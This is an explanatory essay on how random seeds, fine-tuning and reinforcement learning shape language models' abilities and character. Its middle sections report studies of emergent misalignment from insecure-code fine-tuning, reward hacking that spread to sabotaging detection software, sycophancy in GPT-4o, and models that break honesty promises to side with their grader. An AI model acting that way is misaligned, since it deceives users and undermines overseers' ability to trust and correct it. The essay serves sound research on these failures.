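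In two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, with seeds 3 and 4, the loss suddenly spiked and accuracy dropped. The other eight runs at that size used the same code and documents and went smoothly. Statistics such as the size and spread of the weights showed the two runs departing from the usual sequence of stages long before their accuracy fell. But the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably, which was too late to save much computing.

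*PolyPythias* does not settle whether repeated pretraining makes shortcuts more variable, because its tests were not designed to expose shortcuts. It also cannot separate the effect of starting weights from that of data order, because each new seed changed both.

A closer comparison of the same family of models found that agreement between seeds rises and falls during training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five seeds gave to every possible next token. They measured the difference between two models, p and q, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

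KL(p, q) = the sum, over all tokens, of p(token) × log(p(token) / q(token))

This is 0 when the two models give identical probabilities. It is 0.51 if one model gives "mat" and "rug" a probability of 0.5 each and the other gives "mat" 0.9 and "rug" 0.1.

For about the first 16 steps, every model gave all tokens nearly equal probabilities. Up to about step 256, the models grew more alike as they learned how common each token is. They then drifted apart until about step 2,000, when each was starting to use context in its own way. The loss fell throughout, so the models were getting better at prediction while growing less alike. After that, the larger models slowly grew more alike again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun.

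The models agreed most on common tokens and function words such as "the", "she" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they were further apart at the end of training than at the start. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott reports that larger models also agree more across seeds in other behaviours, such as choosing between "I gave him the ball" and "I gave the ball to him". This suggests that seeds matter less as models grow, at least for ordinary text. However, the two failed runs in *PolyPythias* were both at the largest size.

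### Saphra's argument from evolution

Naomi Saphra, a computer scientist who worked on *PolyPythias*, thinks researchers should study models the way evolutionary biologists study organisms. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she adapts a geneticist's remark about biology: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent". Stochastic gradient descent is the basic update rule of training. Most researchers who look inside networks study how a finished model works. Saphra wants to know why it came to work that way, because some of its structures may be left over from early training and no longer useful, like the human tailbone.

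Her example comes from networks that classify images. Some units in these networks respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. When researchers stopped such units from forming during training, the networks classified images better, so a unit's strong response to cats doesn't show that the network needs it to recognise them. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which Saphra co-wrote, cites later work showing that these units are a remnant of early training.

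Researchers often test a structure by switching it off in the finished model. Saphra considers this insufficient. If disabling a unit makes a model worse at French, the unit may help produce French, or it may simply interact with many other parts of the network. Researchers can also check the training history, because a structure that produces an ability should appear at about the same time as the ability. They can also compare runs with different seeds. If the runs that developed a structure are also the ones that show a behaviour, the two are more likely to be connected.

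Saphra also says that small events early in training can permanently change how a model develops, but that some matter much less than one would expect. An analogy with evolution cannot show which events matter, so researchers have to change something early in training and see whether the finished model is different.

### A structure that appeared before grammar

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues ran this kind of experiment in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). They trained BERT models from scratch on books and Wikipedia, with three seeds for each version.

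A transformer such as BERT has many attention heads, each of which determines how much information a word takes from each of the others. Some heads come to link grammatically related words. In "builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to its adjective, "ugly", and another to its verb, "builds". The researchers called this syntactic attention structure and measured it by checking how often a word's strongest links matched those in a standard grammatical analysis of the sentence.

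With every seed, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The syntactic structure appeared abruptly at the start of this drop. Soon afterwards, the models improved sharply at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The sequence suggested that the grammatical skill depended on the structure, but both could have had some other cause. To find out, the researchers added a term to the training objective:

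new loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ penalises attention between linked words and so suppresses the structure, while a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages across three seeds were:

| Treatment of the structure | Loss (lower is better) | Grammar test | General language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
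| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

When the researchers suppressed the structure throughout training, the models' grammatical skill never jumped. The models still learned some grammar, since they scored above the 50% that guessing would give. But the penalty used to suppress the structure discourages a model from looking at the words it needs to judge grammar, so the low score could come from the penalty itself rather than from the missing structure.

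The runs in which the researchers removed the penalty partway through are better evidence. Under the penalty, the models found a different strategy for predicting words at around step 6,000. If the researchers removed the penalty well before this, the syntactic structure still appeared, sooner and more strongly than usual. If they removed it long afterwards, the structure never made its sudden appearance, and the models did somewhat worse than those that never had the penalty, even though they spent the rest of training with the ordinary objective. The worst models came from runs in which the penalty ended while the other strategy was taking hold.

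Models with the same architecture, text and, for most of training, the same objective ended up different because of what happened early in training. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two strategies compete, and that a model that adopts the alternative strategy first cannot then go through the usual change.

The small benefit of brief suppression in the experiment was no longer significant after longer training. Among ordinary runs, seeds with more syntactic structure did not have better grammar, which may mean that a model needs some of this structure but gains nothing from more. The lasting differences came from deliberate interference, and without it every seed went through the same two stages in the same order. The experiment therefore shows that early events can permanently change a model, but not that chance events in ordinary training often do.

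### From explaining models to predicting them

*Position* builds a general argument on work like this. Biderman and colleagues complain that developers mostly wait until a model misbehaves and then try to correct it with further training, much as film-makers leave problems to be fixed in post-production. They want a science that explains why training produces a behaviour, and they propose three signs of progress: researchers can predict a property before a run ends, intervene when a run is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the properties they want.

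Developers can already estimate a model's final loss accurately before training starts, using its size and the amount of computing. They have no comparable way to predict most abilities and biases. For instance, training an image generator on pictures that show the real share of women in each profession does not make its output match that share, and nobody knows what share would.

Researchers who study how training shapes a model have to decide which details are worth explaining. Those who average results over several seeds treat the differences between seeds as noise. Biderman and colleagues cite a study by Tigges and colleagues in which the general mechanisms stayed the same across model sizes and stages of training, although the units that carried them out kept changing. A claim about a mechanism may therefore hold for many models even when a claim about a specific unit, such as unit 347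 in layer 8, is true of only one model at one point in training.

The researchers who built the original Pythia models expected a model to be more likely to memorise passages that came late in training. Their first tests found no effect of order, but later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction. Models gradually forget early passages that do not come up again, but they take in new passages most readily about 10% to 20% of the way through training. Even when researchers know the dataset and its order, they still have to train a large model to find out reliably which passages it will memorise.

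Some engineers reply that they don't need such a theory as long as models keep improving. Biderman and colleagues accept that trial and error has worked, but say it gives little warning of failures and little guidance when the scale changes. Others think networks are too complex, or training too random, for any theory. Biderman and colleagues answer that thermodynamics and genetics also deal with random processes. Both answers are reasonable, but the successes these researchers can cite so far are mostly predictions of loss and findings about small models.

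### Evidence that different models converge

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that separately trained models have more and more in common, which would mean that history does not decide everything about a model. A representation is the list of numbers a network computes for an input, and a network usually gives similar lists to inputs it treats as similar. The hypothesis is that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the models have different architectures, objectives and kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind what people perceive.

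"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, it found the nearest other pictures according to the vision model and the nearest other captions according to the language model, then counted how many of these neighbours belonged to the same picture-caption pairs. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, the most capable ones were also the most alike.

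Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why models might converge even when their training data differ. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. Betker makes the narrower claim that models converge when they share a dataset.

The agreement is far from complete. The highest score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, where 1 means identical neighbours. That is far above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance with ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures, but it means that pair shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong agreement.

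Several papers in 2026 questioned how to measure convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity scores rise simply because networks are larger. A wider network has more numbers in each representation, which raises the score even for unrelated data. A deeper network has more layers, so researchers who report the best match among all pairs of layers are more likely to find a high score by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, recalculated the scores, and treated the results as the zero point.

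The correction weakened the correlation between similarity and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure of a representation's overall arrangement, but the correlation stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable models represent the same things as close to each other, but not at the same distances.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that this correction can remove a real trend when researchers take the best match over many layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the overall arrangement in larger language models still tended to be more similar to that in vision models. They consider overall convergence an open question. They also discuss a finding by Koepke and colleagues that the share of common neighbours falls sharply when the test set is much larger. With more pictures, the ten nearest neighbours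 are closer together, so part of the drop occurs because the test requires finer distinctions.

Models with similar representations can also behave differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights represent their inputs in similar ways but reason differently, and that their representations were most similar on hard problems, where reasoning failed. Networks with random weights had even more similar representations than trained ones, so part of the similarity must come from the architecture. This gives the code-only view some support, since the architecture is part of the code. But an untrained network can do almost nothing, so a similarity it shares with a trained network is little evidence of what the trained one has learned.

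All of this is consistent with the results for the 100 copies of BERT, which agreed on most ordinary sentences but disagreed about a kind of sentence that the standard test barely covered. A similarity score averaged over many ordinary inputs could easily miss a difference like that.

### What history decides

In these experiments, training runs tend to give similar results wherever a difference would noticeably raise the loss. Overall accuracy, the probabilities of common words and the order in which basic skills appear hardly depend on the seed, and the main mechanisms often stay the same too. Chance and training order have more influence where several solutions fit the training text about equally well. They affect which shortcut a model uses on unusual sentences, which hard questions it gets wrong, what probabilities it gives to rare words, and which units do which job. The order of the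 text also affects which passages a model memorises.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training data with a wider range of sentence types would leave fewer equally good solutions, so chance would matter less. Larger models may also vary less from run to run, but there is little evidence because companies rarely release more than one run of a large model. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a group that trained ten models, each with 7 billion weights, from different seeds but did not release the saved copies.

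Counting the seed as part of the code does not make these differences easier to foresee. A reader of the *PolyPythias* code could not have predicted from the seed numbers, 3 and 4, that those two runs would fail.

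## How fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change a model's character

Post-training gives an assistant its character, meaning a set of behaviours that tend to occur together, such as honesty, politeness and caution. The training objective alone does not determine that character. Since 2025, researchers have fine-tuned two copies of the same model with the same loss on nearly the same examples and produced models with substantially different characters.

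### Insecure code and hostile answers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges. In each, a user asked for code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples expressed a view about people, politics or AI.

The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also began to give hostile, deceptive or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming, sometimes writing that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called such answers misaligned. On eight open-ended questions they had selected, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. They called the effect emergent misalignment because a narrow change in training had produced a broad change in behaviour.

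According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model for programming. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it.

The most informative control kept the insecure code but had the user explain that they needed flawed code for teaching purposes, such as a class on computer security. Models fine-tuned on these exchanges learned to write essentially the same code, but their answers to other questions did not turn hostile. The architecture, the loss and the assistant's side of the examples were the same in both versions. The only difference was a sentence or so from the user, which meant that the assistant was helping the user by writing insecure code rather than betraying them.

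A defender of the code-only view could reply that the user's sentence is part of the data, and that nobody should expect different data to give the same model. That is fair, but it means that the objective did not determine the model's character. The reply also doesn't help anyone predict the result, because the loss measures how well the model predicts the code in the examples, and its formula doesn't show how the model will later answer a question about humans and AI.

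Most of the fine-tuned model's answers were still ordinary, so a few friendly conversations would not have revealed the change. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions against emergent misalignment can hide it, so that a model passes general tests but still misbehaves when a prompt contains certain cues.

### Cheating on coding tasks

Betley and colleagues wrote their flawed examples on purpose, but ordinary reinforcement learning may have a similar effect by accident, which would be more worrying. Models in training sometimes earn a high reward without doing the task, for example by making a program's tests report success when the program doesn't work. Researchers call this reward hacking.

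In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its commercial models. The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour also worsened on tests that had nothing to do with earning a reward. Anthropic's examples include sabotaging safety research and expressing a desire for world domination. When the researchers asked the model to work on software for detecting reward hacking, in 12% of attempts it tried to make the software less effective.

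Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked on longer tasks as an agent. A model's character can therefore look repaired in the setting where developers train it and remain bad elsewhere.

The researchers then repeated the training, but this time told the model in the prompt that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on nearly every task, and the grading program still rewarded it, but the other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. This technique is called inoculation prompting. As in the insecure-code experiment, how the model generalised from the act depended on whether the surrounding text had permitted it.

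MacDiarmid and colleagues made cheating easier than usual by supplying the information and choosing tasks with known weaknesses. Their experiment shows that real training tasks can produce this kind of spread, but it doesn't measure how often they do. In a paper on reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues cite later work that found inoculation can still leave models with undesirable tendencies.

### Traits passed on through numbers

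In the experiments with code, a careful reader could find something wrong in the training examples. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) removed that clue in *Subliminal Learning*. They prompted one model, the teacher, to have a trait such as an obsession with an animal, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), students sometimes picked up the trait from such data. A student whose teacher loved cats answered "cat" when asked for its favourite animal, and also wrote replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

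The transfer generally occurred only when the student and the teacher started from the same model or from closely matched ones. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a coded message about cats that any capable model could learn to decipher.

A toy network with two weights, a and b, shows how the transfer can work. Suppose that

output about numbers = a + b

output about animals = a

The teacher and the student start with identical weights. Giving the teacher its trait raises its weight a by 0.1, which raises both of its outputs by 0.1. The student then trains to match the teacher's output about numbers. Gradient descent raises the student's a and b by 0.05 each, because both weights affect that output equally. The increase in a also raises the student's output about animals by 0.05, half of the teacher's change, even though the student trained only on numbers.

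Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for small changes. Let d be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the table of rates at which each output on the training inputs changes with each weight. A small training step for the student is then

step = c × Jᵀ J d

where c is a positive number that depends on the learning rate. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is

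d · step = c × |J d|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the training inputs are. If the two models start from different weights, this is no longer guaranteed. In the toy example, a student whose output about animals was −a would learn the opposite of the trait from the same numbers.

It is unclear how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and others have found it in small open-weight models. "Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact" attributes it to LoRA, a popular method that fine-tunes a model with little compute by training a small set of added weights. That explanation is hard to check for the OpenAI models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

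The inherited trait can also fade. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes an experiment that passed a trait down three lineages of ten generations each. A keyword test found the trait in 56% of the first generation's answers and 21% of the tenth's, compared with none of 300 answers from the original model. A measurement of the networks' internal activity fell much less than the behaviour, so a model may keep a trace of a trait it seldom displays.

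These results complicate the advice to look at the data instead of the code. Two datasets that look equally harmless to a person can change a model's character in different ways, and the same dataset can change one model but not another. Anyone who wants to predict the result also needs to know which weights the training started from.

### The assistant as a character

The leading account of these findings starts from what a base model learns. To predict the next line of a novel, a model has to represent who is speaking and what that person wants. In September 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus argued in *Simulators* that people should distinguish the network from the characters in its text. On this view, GPT-3 could produce the words of a liar or a poet without being either.

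The blogger nostalgebraist's essay *the void* (2025) traces the assistant character to early researchers who wrote the start of a dialogue between a person and a helpful AI and let a base model continue it. No such AI existed at the time, so the training text contained little evidence of what one would be like. Nostalgebraist argues that developers specified how the character should speak but not its inner life, so the model had to fill that in from what it had learned, including science fiction and, later, articles about chatbots.

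In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) derived a set of predictions from this idea. All three work at Anthropic, and they don't claim that the basic idea is new. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On this view, the Assistant's traits largely explain how the finished model behaves.

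Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. They expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. Someone who slips a security flaw into a stranger's program is probably careless or malicious, while someone who writes one for a class on security is probably just helpful. This account explains the insecure-code result, its control, and inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare inoculation prompting to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

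One strict version of the account treats fine-tuning as an application of Bayes' rule:

P(character | prompt, answer) is proportional to P(answer | prompt, character) × P(character)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is helpful and a 1% probability that it is malicious. A helpful character would add a flaw unasked 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching rate gives 0.0099 for "helpful" and 0.005 for "malicious". The malicious share of that total is about 34%, so one example of an unrequested flaw raises the probability of malice from 1% to 34%. If the user asks for the flaw and both characters would supply it 90% of the time, the probability of malice stays at 1%.

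This version is too simple. With those numbers, a second example would raise the probability of malice to 96%, and 6,000 would leave almost no doubt. Yet about 80% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were not misaligned. The model may have had other characters available, such as a careless programmer with no ill will. Fine-tuning may also differ from Bayesian updating. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence.

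Other experiments fit the looser account:

- Fine-tuning a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 1870s and most of the 1880s. A person who uses those names probably lived then.
- Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When they told it to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.
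- Tice and colleagues added more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text, and the assistant they trained from it behaved worse. More descriptions of well-behaved AI had the opposite effect.

None of these results follows from the training objective alone. Predicting each one also requires knowing what is associated with what in the pretraining data.

In versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues found a feature of the models' internal activity that they called the "toxic persona". Strengthening the feature made the model's answers worse, and suppressing it made them better. The same feature was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Fine-tuning seems to have drawn on something the model had already learned about such characters, as the persona account predicts.

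Anthropic researchers report similar patterns, which they call persona vectors, for traits such as "evil". In two open-weight models, with 7 billion and 8 billion weights, they could use these patterns to pick out training data that would shift a model's character, which gives developers a warning before they train. In a related study, Lu and colleagues located the Assistant at one end of a direction in the network's activity, near professional, helpful human types. The same direction already existed in the base models.

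Marks and colleagues point out a bias in this evidence. Researchers may find it easier to interpret features that a model has kept from pretraining than ones it develops in post-training. If so, studies of this kind will mostly find features from pretraining, whether or not those features account for most of the model's behavior.

### What would count against the persona account

The account would be doubtful if assistants often behaved unlike any person or character in their training text. Some do behave oddly. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. Researchers have also found near-gibberish strings that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, and it is hard to think of a character such a string would persuade.

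Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to the limits of the network rather than to the character, much as a novel may state that water boils at 50°C because its author doesn't know better. This explanation is reasonable for arithmetic slips, but unless someone specifies in advance which failures it covers, no strange behaviour could refute the account.

The account makes some predictions that researchers could test more strictly. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its hidden instructions private. The developer could train it to reply that it has no instructions, or to reply that it can't reveal them. Both replies protect the secret, but the first is a lie, so the account predicts that training on it will make the assistant more likely to lie about other things. A careful experiment that found no difference would count against the account.

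Accounts differ on whether the Assistant is the only source of goals in the system. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, the network has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. Marks and colleagues contrast this with an "operating system" view, on which the network runs the character as a computer runs a program and has no goals of its own. They also describe an intermediate view, on which post-training builds a simple mechanism that switches between characters. For example, if a company rewarded engagement, the system might change persona whenever a user seemed bored, even though none of the personas aimed to keep users talking.

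In one experiment, researchers wrote an unfinished message in which a user promised to flip a coin, then ask for a probability puzzle if it came up heads or help with a terrible crime if it came up tails. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, including some with heads and tails swapped, it favored the outcome leading to the harmless request on average, while the base model usually gave both outcomes about equal probability.

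A neutral simulator should treat the coin as fair, since the text is the user's and the Assistant can't affect a coin. The result suggests that post-training changed more than the Assistant's own lines. But it could also mean that the model had learned to expect stories that go well for the Assistant, which would still be a kind of simulation. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle which view is right.

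Another explanation is that narrow fine-tuning damages a model's earlier safety training without selecting a new character. "Re-Emergent Misalignment" says in its subtitle that narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety alignment". Such damage could explain why a model stops refusing harmful requests. On its own, it less easily explains the teaching control, because the same insecure code should do similar damage whether or not the user asked for the flaws. One possible reply is that a model already gives requested flaws a high probability, so the gradients are smaller and the weights change less. Comparing models whose weights had changed by the same amount would help distinguish the two explanations.

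The persona account could also become less accurate as training changes. AlphaZero learned to pursue victory through reinforcement learning alone, without any human text that could have given it a character. The more reinforcement learning developers apply to language models, the more the models' goals could come from the reward rather than from a persona. Marks and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but that is their impression rather than a measurement.

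### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

A change in the reward can alter a model's character, as happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the model had become sycophantic. It praised poor ideas, endorsed doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

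The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse for some users.

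OpenAI had tested the model before releasing it. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results and later said that this had been the wrong decision.

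An engineer who knew that the update rewarded approval could reasonably have worried about flattery. But they could not have predicted from this how strong the effect would be, because that depended on how the new reward combined with the others and on what users happened to click. The trial could not settle how strong it was either, because it partly measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery.

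### Models that side with their grader

In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI started from a visible change and looked for its cause. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research set out to measure directly whether reinforcement learning changes whom a model serves.

Reward-seeking is a model's tendency to do whatever it represents its grader as rewarding. The grader is the program that scores the model's answers in training. Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because a model that serves its grader and a model that serves its developers behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Telling the model that the grader and the developers disagree doesn't work well as a test, because the model may recognise it as one and give the answer that would look best.

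The researchers therefore changed what the model had learned about the world by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which, for example, OpenAI's graders favour one style of code and its leadership favours another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. About 4,600 documents covered each side of the disagreement. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI models responded, so the models had no examples of an AI taking sides to imitate.

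If f is a feature of the code, such as double quotation marks, the measure is

gap = logit(rate of f when the grader prefers f) − logit(rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite)

where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), and the other party always prefers the reverse of what the grader does. A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader. The logit keeps the scale from running out when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%.

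An earlier version of the method, which used documents about only one party, failed because models inferred that if the grader liked a feature, users or developers probably liked it too. The researchers therefore could not tell which party a model was serving. To check the new version, they trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. In the published test, which used short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

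They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow over the run. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and European law, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to any document they trained on.

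In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest, but could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. The documents now described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who valued honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who valued finishing the task.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing the task | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in logits |
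|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint could be more honest than the early one or much less honest, depending on what it had learned about the grader. Testing its honesty with only one set of documents would have given a misleading picture of its character.

Reward hacking strengthened the tendency. Højmark and colleagues also measured a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that others had trained to cheat tests for a higher reward. Its average shift in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This offers another way to read the results of MacDiarmid and colleagues. Learning to cheat may teach a model that it is the kind of character who cheats, but it may also teach the model to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly.

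The evidence for these findings is narrow, since it comes from checkpoints that OpenAI did not release, mostly on coding tasks, and the trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports applying the same method to checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and not finding the effect. This shows that reinforcement learning with a checkable reward is not enough to produce the tendency in every model, though the original result could still be correct because o3 and Olmo 3 differ in many ways.

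### Which traits spread

A theory of how traits spread might explain why one training run produces reward-seeking and another does not. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They want to replace arguments about what training "should" favour with measurements, and have tested it on several models and training set-ups.

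Reward is the most obvious pressure, but it isn't the only one. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, a toy model with one score per behaviour changes its scores on average by

change in score = learning rate × probability of the behaviour × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose the model can answer in three ways, two of which earn the full reward. With a learning rate of 1, one update gives:

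| Behaviour | Probability before | Reward | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | +0.12 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.20 | 1 | +0.04 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | −0.16 | 0.16 |

A and B earn the same reward, but A gains more probability because the model produces it more often, so more updates reinforce it. B's probability falls slightly, from 0.200 to 0.197. The research group Geodesic, which studied a toy model of this kind, calls such effects "rich-get-richer dynamics". When two behaviours earn the same reward, reinforcement learning can amplify whichever one the model produced more often at the start. It can therefore increase the influence of the character a model acquired in pretraining and fine-tuning.

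Van der Weij and colleagues' framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If 1,000 successful updates come from 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets about 100 updates. If they come from 1,000 environments, it gets one. A habit of working out what the grader will score highly can earn a reward in every environment, so all 1,000 updates can reinforce it in either case.

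*Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a separate toy model. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even from a very low initial probability, provided that training is diverse enough. The boundary between runs where it dominates and runs where it doesn't is close to a straight line when initial probability and diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales. A toy model leaves out most of what happens in a real run, but the prediction is worth testing because developers often add variety in the hope that a model will learn the intended behaviour instead of a shortcut. Variety does weaken shortcuts that work in only one place, but it does nothing against a strategy that earns the reward everywhere.

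Developers can also use generalisation to encourage good traits. OpenAI added a small amount of data on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare to a realistic reinforcement learning set-up. It reports evidence that this kind of training can give models beneficial traits that carry over to new situations.

Chance can determine traits that the reward leaves unspecified. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, a project described as mostly a toy, Zhong (2026) let a chat model with 2 billion weights set its own reward. After each answer, the software asked the model for a number from 0 to 9 and used it as the reward. Zhong ran this 60 times, 30 with each of two wordings of the question, always from the same starting weights and with the same 2,400 prompts in the same order.

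The 60 runs produced noticeably different characters. Some models claimed human-like feelings, one wrote like a loyal party member, another professed love for the universe, and one praised its own answer as worthy of full marks. Before training, the model had always identified itself as Qwen3.5 and denied having feelings. The claims about feelings are weak evidence of anything, since many of the trained models answered "yes" to almost any question. No developer would train a product this way, because a reward that the model sets for itself barely limits the result. But the 30 runs in each set used the same training code, starting model and prompts, and these did not determine which character appeared.

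## What "emergent" means and whether language models qualify

Betley and colleagues called misalignment "emergent" when it spread from insecure code to questions about people and AI. Other researchers use the word for arithmetic, for in-context learning and for structures inside a network, and they mean different things by it. Four senses bear on the code-only view:

| Sense | What it means | What would count against it |
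|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Small models lack the ability, and it appears abruptly in larger ones | Performance that improves smoothly with size |
| Untrained | The model has the ability although nobody trained it to | Training data full of relevant examples |
| Weakly emergent | The property follows from the system's rules and starting conditions, but only running the system reveals it | A shortcut that gives the answer without a run |
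| High-level | A few summary variables predict what the system does | Predictions that always need the underlying detail |

An ability can be emergent in one sense and not in another. For instance, addition might appear suddenly in large models even though the training text is full of sums.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

The claim that some abilities appear suddenly is striking because language models otherwise improve so steadily. As developers add weights, text and computing power, the loss falls along a predictable curve, which researchers call a scaling law. A simple version for a model with N weights is

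L(N) = (c / N)^a

where c and a are positive numbers that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. If a is 0.1, every tenfold increase in N multiplies the loss by 0.79. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found such trends over a range of more than a million to one. They also found that the size of a network mattered much more than its shape, as Havlík (2025) recounts in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*

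The loss does not show which tasks a model can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. It collects tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better, and concludes that such abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from small models. In three-digit addition, a well-known example, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80% (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025, *Large Language Models and Emergence*). If dangerous abilities also appeared this way, tests on smaller models would give no warning.

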